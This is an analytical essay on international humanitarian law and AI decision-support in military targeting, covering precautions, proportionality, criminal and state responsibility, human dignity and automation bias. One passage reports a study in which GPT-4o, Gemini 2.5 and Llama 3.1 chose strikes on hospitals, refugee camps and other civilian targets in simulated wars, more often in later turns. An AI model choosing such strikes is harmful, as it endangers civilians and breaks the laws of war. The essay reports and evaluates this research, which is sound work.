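The officer may have broken the law whether or not she deserves moral blame for the bakery. The main rules for planning an attack are in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It places several duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and some lawyers conclude from such wording that only people can carry out these duties. *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (Jensen, 2020) rejects that conclusion but still treats the article's precautions as customary law, which also binds states that have not ratified the protocol, such as the United States.

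Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to apply the rules of precaution and proportionality. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and tactics that limit civilian harm, and decide against a disproportionate attack. The article also requires that an attack be called off if it turns out to be unlawful, that civilians be warned if circumstances permit, and that the target least dangerous to civilians be chosen when several are equally useful, but it doesn't specify who must do these things.

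As Queguiner explains, the law requires only feasible precautions. Many governments take "feasible" to mean whatever is practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones. If enemy crews are about to load the rockets, ninety seconds may be all that anyone can spare for checking. But if the limit exists only because headquarters wants forty decisions an hour, more checking was feasible, and headquarters may be the one that broke the rule.

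The delegates who negotiated the protocol disagreed about whom the phrase covered. Switzerland complained that the phrase could burden junior officers with decisions that belonged to the high command. According to the commentary Jensen quotes, most delegations wanted it to cover every situation, including close combat, where a junior officer may have to decide. The high command must therefore train junior officers well enough to decide correctly.

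So the duty to verify entry 17 could fall on the officer, the planners who prepared her list and the commander who set the pace. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Sari, 2026) similarly describes target selection as a process with many stages, in which armed forces gradually narrow down a pool of candidates.

*The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026) describes the view that only people can really apply these rules, because the drafters had people in mind. They surely did, but perhaps only because of what was possible in 1977. The legal scholar Masahiro Kurosaki, whom Jensen quotes, thinks the law focuses on humans for historical reasons and that this could change.

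Owing a duty is different from doing the work it requires. A driver must keep to the speed limit, and she can let cruise control do that, but she still has to pay the fine if it fails. It is harder for her to hand over the duty to drive with due care. Much of the legal dispute is about whether the rules of targeting are more like the speed limit or the duty to drive with due care.

### Weighing a rocket store against a block of flats

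Taylor Woodcock, whose doctoral thesis *Human-machine (learning) interactions* (2026) is about war and law, has argued that proportionality is a standard that people have to interpret for each case. It differs from a precise rule such as a speed limit, which anyone can apply with the right instrument. Woodcock sees human agency as part of this practice of legal reasoning, in which commanders work with their staff and legal advisers.

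Suppose entry 22 on the officer's list really is a rocket store, next to a block of flats. Planners expect the proposed bomb to kill six civilians. A smaller bomb would still destroy the rockets and would probably kill three. Waiting until the residents leave for work would spare nearly everyone, but trucks will collect the rockets at dawn.

The officer must first insist on the smaller bomb, because three of the six deaths are avoidable. She then has to decide whether the other three would be excessive. If the store holds 200 rockets that the enemy plans to fire at a city the next day, she could reasonably approve the strike. If they are practice rockets without warheads, three deaths are almost certainly excessive, even though the estimate of civilian deaths is the same.

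Now suppose the software was trained on thousands of strikes that commanders approved or rejected, and it labels the strike "proportionate" with a score of 0.88. This score measures how closely the strike resembles the ones they approved. If those commanders were careless, the software's scores will reflect their carelessness.

Engineers could instead write a formula that accepts, say, one expected civilian death for every 50 rockets. It would accept up to four deaths for this store, so it would approve the strike even if the rockets were for practice. The engineers could add a line about practice rockets, but the next case might depend on something else, such as a ceasefire due to begin at noon. Whoever chose the number 50 also judged the value of civilian lives without knowing anything about this case.

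Woodcock concludes that software isn't fit to recommend whether an attack is proportionate. Statistical predictions rely on patterns in past cases, while the law requires assessing the present one. Civilian lives and military advantage also can't be measured in a common unit. The judgment is partly moral too, and a machine can't value human life because it has no experience of being alive or mortal.

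This last reason is the weakest, because the law judges an attack by what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the available information, not by whether the commander felt the weight of the decision. The argument from context is stronger, but it depends on what the software can do. Software that could process the intelligence file, request information about warheads and explain its output would be harder to dismiss than software that only produced a score. Even then, it would remain unsettled who had the authority to decide how much civilian harm the military advantage justified.

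Woodcock is less concerned about software that only supplies facts, but it can still distort the decision. If it counts men of a certain age near the store as fighters, it lowers the estimate of civilian deaths before the officer begins to weigh anything. The officer doesn't need a complete technical explanation, but she does need a basic understanding of how the system works and why it produced this output, and she must be able to justify how she used it.

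Numbers influenced these decisions before AI did. American forces used to set a "non-combatant casualty cut-off value", the number of expected civilian deaths above which a commander needed a superior's approval. According to the law professor Geoffrey Corn, it was never meant to define what was lawful, but critics feared that commanders would come to treat any number below it as acceptable. The Pentagon had dropped the values from its doctrine by 2018.

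### Whether it matters who does the weighing

Jensen reads Article 57 as requiring a particular analysis, which a machine may one day do as well as a person or better. On this view, civilians should get the "best application possible" of the law, not just the best that humans can manage. Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's top lawyer, similarly said in 2019 that there was "nothing intrinsically valuable about manually operating a weapon system" and that human control was only a means of following the rules.

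Kurosaki thinks even the standard of the reasonable military commander could be adapted for machines. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* predicts that AI will make some of the law's vaguer terms more objective. This has some appeal, because two reasonable commanders can disagree about the flats, and the residents might prefer a rule that doesn't depend on which commander is on duty.

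Woodcock objects that asking whether machines "comply better" treats the law as if only its effects mattered. An officer who bombs a building without checking that it is a military target has broken the duty to verify, even if the building turns out to hold rockets.

This is a good reply to anyone who judges legality by results alone, but it doesn't refute Jensen, who cares about the quality of the analysis as well as the result. Jensen also accepts that a state may not use an autonomous weapon that can't apply the rules, and doesn't assume that weapons able to apply them already exist. *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) questions the claim that AI improves compliance, and the ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* (2026) warns that new military technologies often increase the risks to civilians.

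However, Jensen's argument also depends on human agency. To show that autonomous weapons leave no gap in accountability, Jensen interprets "those who plan or decide" broadly to include the commanders who send the weapons into battle and the people who develop and approve them. As with moral blame, this still requires agency, but from the people who choose and approve a weapon. They must be able to foresee roughly what it will do.

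The officer's case is also simpler than the ones Jensen discusses, because her software doesn't attack anything. She decides on the attack, so the duties in Article 57 apply to her regardless of the law on autonomous weapons.

### Proving a war crime

Breaking Article 57 isn't always a crime. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack at civilians or civilian property. It also covers disproportionate attacks, but only if the attacker knows the civilian harm will be "clearly excessive". The officer intended to destroy rockets and mistakenly believed they were in the warehouse, so she lacked the intent the crime requires, even if she was careless.

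AI makes it harder to say what the officer knew. Suppose that all forty entries have a score of 0.91, the scores are accurate and the errors are independent. She should then expect about 3.6 entries to be wrong (40 × 0.09), and the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.91⁴⁰, or about 98%. If she approves the whole list, she can be almost certain that she will hit something that isn't a military target, even though she has good reason to believe that each entry probably is one.

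Under the Rome Statute, a person intends a result if she knows it will happen "in the ordinary course of events". A prosecutor could argue that this covers the list as a whole. The defence would reply that she directed each attack at a supposed rocket store and none at civilians. The defence probably has the better argument, because the crime depends on what she aimed at.

Recklessness might be easier to prove, but courts differ on whether it is enough. In the case of Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general who commanded forces besieging Sarajevo, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that a reckless attack on civilians could be wilful. Judges at the International Criminal Court have interpreted its statute more strictly. Even under the tribunal's test, a prosecutor would have to show that the officer knew of the danger and accepted it, which would be difficult if nobody had told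 her about the trucks.

A prosecutor would also need evidence of what was on the officer's screen, what she understood about it and whether she had any real chance to check it. *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) observes that concerns about accountability for errors persist even though such tools remain under human oversight. An officer who oversees the tool can be put on trial, but her role does not establish the intent required for a conviction.

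The supplier may know more about the software's faults than she does. *Contemporary accomplices* (2026), an article on the ICRC's law blog, considers whether providers of AI targeting systems could be liable under the Rome Statute. The International Criminal Court can try people but not companies, so a prosecutor would have to charge an executive or an engineer. The statute's rule on assisting a crime requires the person to have helped "for the purpose of facilitating" it, and someone who only wanted to sell software could deny having that purpose.

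### What commanders must prevent and punish

Commanders have their own duties under Articles 86 and 87 of the protocol. They must make sure that their troops know the law, prevent violations where they can, report those that happen and, where appropriate, discipline or prosecute the people responsible. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) includes these duties among the legal risks for defence organisations that use AI.

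A commander can be guilty of a crime for neglecting this duty, but normally only if a subordinate has committed a crime. The software can't commit one, and the officer who used it didn't commit one if she lacked intent. So although command responsibility is meant to reach people above the person who fires the weapon, a prosecutor may have no underlying crime on which to base a case against the commander.

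The duty to prevent violations is more useful here because it covers breaches of the protocol that aren't crimes, such as failing to check a target properly. Suppose images taken after the strike show that it hit a bakery. The commander now has reason to suspect the software. If she keeps using it at the same pace without finding out what went wrong, she is failing in her own duty, and she will find it much harder to plead ignorance if it happens again.

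Jensen also cites a proposal by the law professor Laura Dickinson to rely more on administrative accountability. An air force can hold an inquiry, suspend someone or change its procedures without proving intent. This is probably the quickest way to fix the software, but the air force would be investigating itself.

### Why a state can be liable when no individual is

A state is responsible under international law if its conduct, which includes the conduct of its armed forces, breaks one of its obligations. Responsibility does not normally require proof that the state or its soldiers intended the violation, although a few rules, such as the ban on genocide, do require intent.

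Boutin sees a possible difficulty in the first step. A state can act only through people, so there must be some human act or omission behind the violation. If an operator had no real influence on what a system did, it is doubtful that her conduct caused the violation.

Boutin traces a state's responsibility to the people who influenced the outcome. If a soldier uses image recognition as an aid while watching the target, the soldier's own conduct is enough to make the state responsible. If an air-defence system fires automatically, the relevant conduct is that of the people who decided to activate it and set its limits, because an operator with a few seconds to abort has little influence. With decision-support software, an officer's approval may be enough if she could assess the recommendations. Otherwise, the state is responsible through whoever decided to adopt the software and use it in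 this way.

Boutin also considers future systems so independent that no human conduct explains what they do. Lawyers could then treat the machine as an agent of the state, but Boutin opposes this because it would support the idea of machines as legal persons.

Pacholska (2022) takes a simpler view in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, accepting that AI can complicate individual responsibility but seeing no unique problem for state responsibility. The officer belongs to the armed forces and pressed the key on duty, which is arguably all that attribution to the state requires. Both approaches make the state responsible for her strike, but Boutin's has the advantage of identifying whose decisions have to change.

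So the bakers' state could have a good claim against the officer's state even if every criminal case failed, because it wouldn't have to show that anyone wanted to kill bakers. It could argue that the air force hadn't done everything feasible to verify the target, since the officer could have been warned about the trucks or given twenty minutes of video. It could also argue that the air force was at fault for buying the software without testing it properly. On Boutin's account, a state must seek out this information and is not excused by wilful blindness.

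If the air force had taken every feasible precaution and still made an honest mistake, there may have been no violation, and the claim would then fail. Boutin raises the possibility of strict liability, which would make a state pay even if it had been careful, but states would have to adopt new rules for it. A claim also needs a court that can hear it. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its authority, and the bakers' relatives can't bring one there themselves.

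States could try to avoid responsibility by giving targeting software to an allied militia. According to Alternatives Humanitaires (2026), the International Court of Justice requires proof that the state directed or enforced the violations, while the Yugoslavia tribunal required only overall control of the group. The journal prefers the tribunal's test because AI makes specific instructions hard to prove. But the International Court of Justice rejected that test for state responsibility in 2007, so the journal is proposing a change to the law.

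### How much of this is already law

The law already gives people and states duties that they can't transfer to software. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that the parties to the UN weapons convention have affirmed that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons, because accountability can't pass to machines. Somebody must verify targets as far as is feasible and decide whether the expected harm is excessive, and commanders must act when they learn of violations. People can't do these things without some understanding, time and power to change the outcome, so to that extent the law requires human agency even though it doesn't use the term.

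The law doesn't clearly require the same person to have agency over every target. The ICRC holds that people must make judgments specific to the context of an attack, and that systems must allow this. But in 2020 Jensen found no agreement among states that the law requires human judgment in selecting and attacking targets, and the recent negotiations in Geneva have not settled the matter. A commander who confines an autonomous weapon to an empty stretch of sea may be able to judge in advance, but an early judgment about a town soon becomes outdated because people come and go.

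Some of advocates' demands go beyond existing law. Human Rights Watch lists calls for states to ensure that decisions to use force are always "deliberative and informed" and that AI doesn't make life-and-death decisions in practice. It also recommends that states *reaffirm* that AI must not lower the standard of protection for civilians, which is already a legal obligation. The demand for deliberation is partly a proposal, because no treaty sets a minimum time for a decision or a level of understanding that an operator must reach. Woodcock concludes that software shouldn't recommend whether attacks are proportionate, but this is also an interpretation of the law, and states haven't adopted it as a ban.

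If the aircraft could have left an hour later without losing any military advantage, the existing duty to do everything feasible was a good legal reason to give the officer more than ninety seconds, so she doesn't have to wait for a new treaty.

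## Why good technical performance is held to be insufficient

Giving the officer more time helps only if she uses it to catch mistakes. If software could pick out civilian buildings better than she could even with twenty minutes of video, her power to overrule it might cause more deaths than it prevented. Some people who put performance first think armed forces would then have a duty to let the software decide.

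### Robots without fear or anger

The best-known argument of this kind, made by the roboticist Ronald Arkin, begins with how badly people behave in war. His paper *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* cites a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General's office on soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10% admitted to mistreating civilians by hitting or kicking them or damaging property unnecessarily. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the marines agreed that troops should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect. If a comrade injured or killed an innocent person, just 55% of the soldiers and 40% of the marines said they would report it. Angry troops were about twice as likely as calm ones to mistreat civilians.

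A robot wouldn't get angry or need to protect itself. If a car fails to stop at a checkpoint, a soldier may shoot before knowing who is inside, while a robot could wait and risk destruction. Arkin adds that people under stress tend to notice only what fits their expectations, which may have contributed to the American warship USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Robots might also carry better sensors, combine information faster and report abuses by the soldiers beside them.

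In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin concludes that if robots could obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, there might even be a moral imperative to use them. Arkin points out that Human Rights Watch has said something similar about using precision-guided weapons in cities. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* likewise warns that a commander who refuses a less harmful AI option accepts avoidable harm "for the sake of moral safety".

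Arkin expects robots to follow the laws of war better than soldiers do, but only in narrow situations and after long research. Others sometimes overstate this claim. Article 36's *War criminality* (2022) quotes the writer Paul Scharre's summary, in which robots would be incapable of breaking those laws. Arkin's prototype ran only in simulation. Arkin also supported a moratorium on such weapons until they met international standards, and thinks a human must always bear responsibility for their use.

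The survey from Iraq is weak evidence about the officer with the forty targets, because nobody is shooting at her and she has lost no friends that night. If she makes mistakes, it will probably be because she lacks information. CNA's finding that misidentification caused about half of the civilian harm from American forces is therefore better evidence for giving her job to a machine.

### Judging the machine by its results

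On the first day of the war with Iran, in February 2026, an American strike destroyed a school in Minab and killed more than a hundred children. A preliminary American military investigation concluded that the strike relied on outdated intelligence. Public satellite pictures would have shown a sports field next to the building. American forces used AI to process intelligence in the campaign. It isn't publicly known whether software contributed to this mistake, but people had approved the target.

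Some people conclude from Minab that armed forces should worry less about whether a person approves each strike and more about testing systems against hundreds of benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing them. Engineers would first measure how often the existing human process harms civilians. They would then break targeting into small tasks, give each to a separate program, and accept a program only if it beat people at that task under realistic conditions. One program might just warn that a picture was too old, which could have saved the school.

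Supporters of this approach compare AI to a cruise missile. A naval officer can responsibly order a missile strike without understanding the guidance software, as long as she knows what the missile can do and how it tends to fail.

They have a point, but it isn't really an argument against human agency. Knowing how a system tends to fail is a large part of what AutoPractices means by understanding it. If the air force had tested its software on buildings with night deliveries and told the officer the result, she would have had reason to doubt entry 17. She would still have needed enough time to act on that doubt and the power to reject the strike.

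### Someone has to choose the measure

Suppose an army is looking for 1,000 fighters in a district of 100,000 people. Its software detects 90% of the fighters and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

The software therefore flags 900 fighters and 990 of the 99,000 civilians. It classifies 98,910 people correctly, so it is 98.9% accurate. Yet 990 of the 1,890 people it flags, or 52%, are civilians.

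A useless program that flagged nobody would have a higher accuracy, 99%, because nearly everyone in the district is a civilian. The engineers could also make the software more cautious, so that it flagged people only on stronger evidence. Suppose it then detected 60% of the fighters and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the civilians:

| Setting | Fighters flagged | Fighters missed | Civilians flagged | Accuracy |
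|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nobody | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 99.0% |
| Cautious | 600 | 400 | 99 | 99.5% |
| Original | 900 | 100 | 990 | 98.9% |

The cautious setting wrongly flags 99 civilians, down from 990 with the original setting, but it misses 300 more fighters. Engineers can calculate that trade-off, but they can't determine from the data alone whether to accept it. That depends on what the missed fighters are likely to do and on what the army does to the people it flags. Wrongly flagging 990 civilians may be tolerable if soldiers only ask them a few questions at a checkpoint, but even 99 is far too many if the air force bombs their homes.

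American forces made similar choices before they had AI, when they set casualty cut-off values for strikes. Nobody could have derived these values from a test. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, reports a value of 30 expected civilian deaths for the 2003 invasion of Iraq and 35 for Afghanistan in 2008.

Even counting the dead involves a choice between looking at the total and looking at who is put at risk. Suppose new software cuts civilian deaths in a campaign from 100 to 20, but the number of night workers among them rises from 5 to 15. The total is much lower, though night workers are now three times as likely to die. Simpson and Müller would object to this, as they do to any policy that endangers a minority.

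A person could do worse than the software. An analyst who found the same 90% of fighters but wrongly flagged 2% of the civilians would put 1,980 civilians on the list, twice as many as the software. People still have to decide which mistakes to accept, but a general could make that decision months before anyone used the system.

### When the war stops resembling the test

Software can keep the same error rates and still produce a much worse list in a new place. If half of the 100,000 people were fighters, the original software would flag 45,000 fighters and 500 civilians, so only about 1% of its list would be civilians. If an army tested it near a front line and then used it in a quiet town with few fighters, civilians would make up a much larger share of the list than in the test.

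The error rates can change too. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* describes software that learned in cities to treat certain behaviour as hostile, although the same behaviour is normal in the countryside. The software still works as its makers designed it, so it is reliable in the engineering sense, but it mistakes farmers' ordinary behaviour for hostility.

An enemy can also deliberately cause the software to make errors. Suppose the fighters in the district learn that it tracks phones and swap theirs with civilians. The software now detects only 45% of the fighters and wrongly flags 2% of the civilians. It lists 450 fighters and 1,980 civilians, so about four out of five people on the list are civilians. Its accuracy has only fallen from 98.9% to 97.5%, and a commander who watched that number alone might not notice anything wrong.

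Drinkall's study shows how much the design of a test can matter. It tested three language models (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1) in a simulated air conflict. In each simulation, one model played all six countries for 14 turns, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from diplomacy to air strikes. Five of the actions were strikes on civilian targets, such as a hospital or a refugee camp, and another five were strikes on "dual-use" targets, such as a bridge or a power station, which an army may sometimes lawfully attack. Each model played 30 simulations, ten each in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

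Drinkall gave each strike on a civilian or dual-use target an expected number of deaths, based on three real attacks on that type of target. The numbers ranged from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area.

| Model | Simulations with a civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Expected deaths per strike, turns 1–4 | Expected deaths per strike, turns 10–14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | two-thirds | 3.47 | 24.9 | 37.4 |
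| GPT-4o | one-third | 1.50 | 13.4 | 22.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 | one-sixth | 0.90 | 12.5 | 23.3 |

All three models chose strikes that an army could not lawfully carry out. Llama chose nearly four times as many as Gemini, so an army's choice of model affects how much legal risk it takes. The region made little difference. The most important finding here is that expected deaths rose over time, because a test that stopped after four turns would have made every model look safer than it was.

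Drinkall's results don't predict what a military system would do. Half of the available actions were strikes, which may have made the models more likely to attack. Companies have since released much more capable models, and an army would probably adapt a model before using it. *WARBENCH* (2026), a newer benchmark, also tests commercial models under extreme simulated stress to look for blind spots about international law. Drinkall's study also had no human players for comparison, so it can't show that officers would have spared more hospitals.

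These problems are reasons to test systems better and to have people who can withdraw a system when it stops working, but they don't show that a person has to approve every target. An enemy can also fool the officer who approves targets, and she may take longer to notice than engineers would take to notice that a system had been fooled.

### Whether a machine can respect the people it kills

In *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, evidence to a British parliamentary committee, Enemark separates arguments about outcomes from arguments about agency. A critic who doubts that a weapon has been tested well enough is arguing about outcomes, and better tests might persuade her. Critics who argue from agency would object even if the weapon never made a mistake.

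Many arguments that good technical performance is insufficient appeal to human dignity. *Crimes of Dispassion* (Renic and Schwarz, 2023) quotes Christof Heyns, a former UN expert on unlawful killings, who thought that autonomous weapons treat people as objects. Someone facing such a weapon can't plead for mercy or even hope for it, because no person is there to grant it. A soldier who sees an enemy bathing in a river may decide not to shoot, although the law would allow it. Enemark notes that people have sometimes shown mercy of this kind, and doubts that AI could.

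An obvious reply is that a shell that someone fires from 20 kilometres away can't show mercy either. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, acknowledge that critics have had difficulty explaining why it matters morally whether a person or a machine kills a soldier. They argue that it matters because soldiers give up their right not to be attacked only to other human beings, who can understand what a life is worth.

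Renic and Schwarz answer that the insult lies in how the attacker chooses the target, regardless of the physical harm. The gunner's shell plays no part in deciding who is an enemy, but an autonomous weapon does something closer to deciding, because it sorts people into categories without being able to consider what any of them deserves.

But a commander also decided to send the weapon. Sparrow, who raised the problem of responsibility for killer robots, addresses this in a later article, *Robots and respect*. The objection about respect is strong if the robot itself does the killing, but if the robot is only a means soldiers use, whether it shows disrespect depends largely on convention. Sparrow still thinks the objection is enough to justify a ban.

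Conventions can matter a great deal. Burial customs differ around the world, but an army that dumped enemy bodies in a rubbish pit would insult the families everywhere. In *Ethical challenges in AI-enhanced military operations*, a collection edited by Lucas, Syse and colleagues (2023), Richard Dean discusses whether armed forces should respect the public's revulsion at these weapons. However, an objection based on public attitudes would weaken if people got used to the weapons.

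In *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, Kahn (2022) proposes a test that a machine might pass. Under this test, an attack in a just war respects dignity if it is militarily necessary, distinguishes fighters from civilians, doesn't target civilians and keeps accidental harm to them as low as possible. To pass, a weapon would have to act just as a responsible soldier would. Kahn leaves open whether any weapon can do so.

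Kahn's test makes respect for dignity a kind of performance, a view Heyns would surely have rejected. One advantage of the test is that engineers can check whether a weapon meets at least part of the standard. But it leaves out whether anyone considered if the person should die. A family who learned that no one had considered this about their son would take little comfort in hearing that the machine had done what a good soldier would have done.

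This last complaint also applies to the officer. She technically meets Heyns's demand because she is human, but if she only has time to read a score and press a key, nobody has really considered the people in the building. To address this, an argument from dignity would have to require human agency rather than just a human operator.

### Doing the right thing for the right reason

The philosophers Purves, Jenkins and Strawser have tried to say what is wrong with an autonomous weapon even if its technology works perfectly. *Should we stop killer robots* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2015) explains and criticises their argument.

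Purves and colleagues distinguish three kinds of mistake. A weapon attacking the rocket store at entry 22 could fail to detect the flats next door, which is a factual mistake. It could detect the residents and kill them to destroy a few practice rockets, which is a moral mistake. Or it could make a sound decision but fire too late, which is a mistake in carrying out the decision. They accept that machines may become better than people at getting the facts right and carrying out decisions. They think machines would still make moral mistakes, because programmers would need to write moral judgment down as a complete set of rules, and no such set exists.

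Philosophical Disquisitions doubts that programmers would need a complete set of moral rules, because machine learning lets a system find its own patterns in thousands of examples. This argument has become stronger since 2015, as today's language models learn in this way and can discuss moral cases that nobody wrote a rule for. They don't always answer well, but the lack of a complete set of such rules no longer looks like the main obstacle.

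The philosophers also have to explain why a soldier should be preferred to a machine that makes fewer mistakes. Suppose a soldier with excellent moral judgment picks the wrong target 20% of the time because battle is confusing, while a machine with no moral judgment does so 5% of the time. Over 100 attacks, the soldier makes 15 more mistakes than the machine. It seems hard to justify those mistakes to the victims by saying that the soldier had the right values.

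Purves, Jenkins and Strawser reply that people who fight should also act for the right reasons. They imagine a racist who joins the army because he wants to kill people of a certain ethnicity, but who attacks only lawful targets. They also imagine a sociopath who follows every rule without caring about anyone. Most people would be uneasy about sending either man to war, even if his record were perfect. A machine resembles the sociopath because it can't act for moral reasons, even when it does what morality requires.

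A machine is more like the sociopath than the racist, since it doesn't hate anyone. But the unease about the sociopath could also come from doubt about what he will do next. A real sociopath might behave well only while someone was watching, so his record would be a poor guide. If people could be certain that he would always follow the rules, they might mind less. And even when a machine fires, the commander who chose to send it acted for reasons.

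The philosophers don't treat their objection as decisive. They think there is always a moral reason against letting a machine make life-or-death decisions, but that a large enough improvement in its conduct could outweigh that reason. One of their examples is a landmine that could tell soldiers from civilians. Unlike an ordinary mine, it would choose whom to kill, and would do so without the right reasons. They accept that it would also spare children, and that this counts in its favour.

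### Cold violence

Arkin treats emotion as the main cause of atrocities. Renic and Schwarz think this leaves out much of the history of mass killing, which people have often organised calmly. British commanders in the Boer War, for example, cleared the countryside in systematic drives and measured their success by a weekly "bag" of people killed, captured or wounded.

The American war in Vietnam is relevant to the debate about performance. Robert McNamara, a former head of Ford who ran the Pentagon, believed that enough data would make war controllable, and his department measured progress by counting enemy bodies. Units that needed a high count had a reason to treat almost any dead Vietnamese person as an enemy, and some of them killed civilians.

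Renic and Schwarz draw on the psychologist Herbert Kelman to explain how ordinary people take part in such killing. Someone in authority approves it, the work becomes a routine that raises few moral questions, and the victims stop seeming fully human. Renic and Schwarz expect autonomous weapons to encourage all three, because a machine seems authoritative, divides the work into small technical tasks and turns people into data. They stress that they aren't equating these weapons with genocide.

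This history is limited as evidence about machines because people did the killing in Vietnam, without artificial intelligence. A robot that wouldn't fire without evidence of a weapon might have killed fewer farmers than soldiers did under pressure to raise the body count. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, whom Renic and Schwarz quote, argues that autonomous weapons only carry out targeting rules that people gave them. Renic and Schwarz reply that engineers train these systems as well as program them, so nobody writes down all the rules. The argument continued in a journal symposium, where Schwarz and Renic (2025) answered, in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, Heller's critique of how opponents of autonomous weapons use the idea of "the human".

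The history is better evidence about performance measures and target categories. The body count was a performance measure, and commanders met it by killing the wrong people. Renic and Schwarz describe a similar decline in the American drone programme. Officials first justified it as a response to confirmed terrorists at the highest level, but the standard for choosing targets dropped as strikes became routine. Barack Obama later said that the machinery had become "too easy" to use and that he had to impose reforms. More accurate drones wouldn't have prevented this, because they would still have hit whoever their users counted as an enemy.

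### If the machine were far safer

Suppose independent inspectors have tested a targeting machine for years, in real wars and against enemies who tried to fool it. Officers working without it kill 100 civilians per 1,000 strikes. The machine working alone kills 20, and no group of civilians is worse off than before. If an officer may veto its choices, the number rises to 30, because planners replace some of the strikes she rejects with riskier ones. Arkin never claimed to have built such a machine, but anyone making a serious case for human agency has to say what should happen if somebody does.

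Requiring the officer's approval would then result in ten more civilian deaths in every 1,000 strikes. An argument from uncertainty can't justify that, because the example has none. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser could accept that such a large gain outweighs their objection. Civilians near a target would have little reason to want a human to decide if that made them more likely to die.

The argument from dignity is stronger when applied to the soldiers whom the machine kills on purpose. The fall from 100 civilian deaths to 20 does not help an enemy soldier who might have surrendered to a person. Someone who agrees with Heyns could still object on that soldier's behalf, but she would have to say how many civilians she would let die to uphold the objection. Most people would probably consider ten in every 1,000 strikes too many.

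Enemark's arguments about outcomes are harder to dismiss. Supporters of autonomous weapons usually compare them with people at their worst, and in this example the comparison is with officers in their present conditions. If those officers have ninety seconds per target and no training on how the software fails, the figure of 100 deaths is weak evidence of how well people can perform. An air force might reduce the deaths to 15 by giving officers more time and letting them use the machine as a second opinion. The inspectors should at least test that arrangement before they recommend removing the officer.

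Enemark also warns that political violence could increase overall even if each attack involves fewer injustices. At 20 civilian deaths per 1,000 strikes, the machine is five times safer than the officers, who kill 100. But if it is so cheap and convenient that the government orders 6,000 strikes instead of 1,000, it will kill 120 civilians, more than the officers did. The machine's safety record cannot show whether those extra 5,000 strikes should happen.

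So the example refutes the claim that a person must approve each target whatever the consequences. The air force still needs people who understand the machine well enough to decide whom it may attack and how often, and who can stop using it when the war changes. They must also answer for the 20 deaths that still occur, since responsibility requires agency however few people die. If the officer with the forty targets isn't one of these people, the air force should take her off the approval step, because keeping her there would lead to more deaths and leave her to take the blame.

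## How people lose agency while staying in the loop

Suppose the air force keeps the officer on the approval step, so that no aircraft leaves until she presses a key. She may still decide almost nothing, in which case human control is only nominal. Boardman and McNeish call this an "illusion of human control", and Bode warns that the person in the loop can become "ornamental".

The illusion is hard to see from outside. An inspector visiting the operations centre would find a trained officer, a list of targets and a working reject key. If the officer had approved all forty targets, the inspector would struggle to tell whether the software had been right every time or the officer had stopped checking around the sixth.

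### A score without its context

Agency begins with understanding, but the officer may not know how the software reached its score. She may also not know what surrounds the target because, as Bode points out, the output lacks the context people need to make sense of human behaviour. An analyst who had once driven through the town might remember that it holds a bread market every morning, which isn't in the file for entry 17.

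Combining many sources into one number also hides which of them were weak. The warehouse could score 0.91 because three recent sources agree, or because one old photograph looks very convincing. The officer would want to treat those cases differently, but they look the same on her screen.

*Who is controlling whom?* (2023), a study of AI in security decisions, used experiments to question whether people can control a system whose behavior they can't predict. It considers reversing the roles, so that a person makes the operational decision and the AI checks it. The officer would study the video herself, and the software would warn her if a picture was out of date. She would understand her decisions better, but she could not make forty of them in an hour.

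A little general knowledge about AI may do harm. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to tell from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they completed ten test rounds, with parts of the aircraft hidden and 7 or 10 seconds for each round. In most test rounds, after giving an initial answer, they received a suggestion from an AI or a human analyst that was right or wrong at random. They could then change their answer.

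People with the least background in AI had a 20% chance of switching their answer after advice from the AI, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know a little about AI overestimate how well they understand it. The pattern is plausible, but switching isn't always a mistake, because some of the advice was right. The switching rates are therefore a better measure of how much people relied on the AI than of automation bias, which is relying on it too much.

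### Ninety seconds and a machine that is usually right

Automation bias mainly damages deliberation. It can lead to an error of commission, in which someone acts on a wrong output, as the officer does if she approves the bakery. It can also lead to an error of omission, in which someone misses a danger because the machine raised no alarm. If the real rocket store never appears on the list, she probably won't look for it. Experiments on targeting have mostly tested for errors of commission, which are easier to set up.

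Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) ran the most striking of these experiments, reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants saw eight aerial images for 650 milliseconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the images again without its symbol and had to recall which symbol it had carried. After a robot gave its opinion, they answered again and chose whether to fire a missile. The researchers had warned them that mistakes could kill children. The robot had said it could be wrong, but nobody had told participants its opinions were random.

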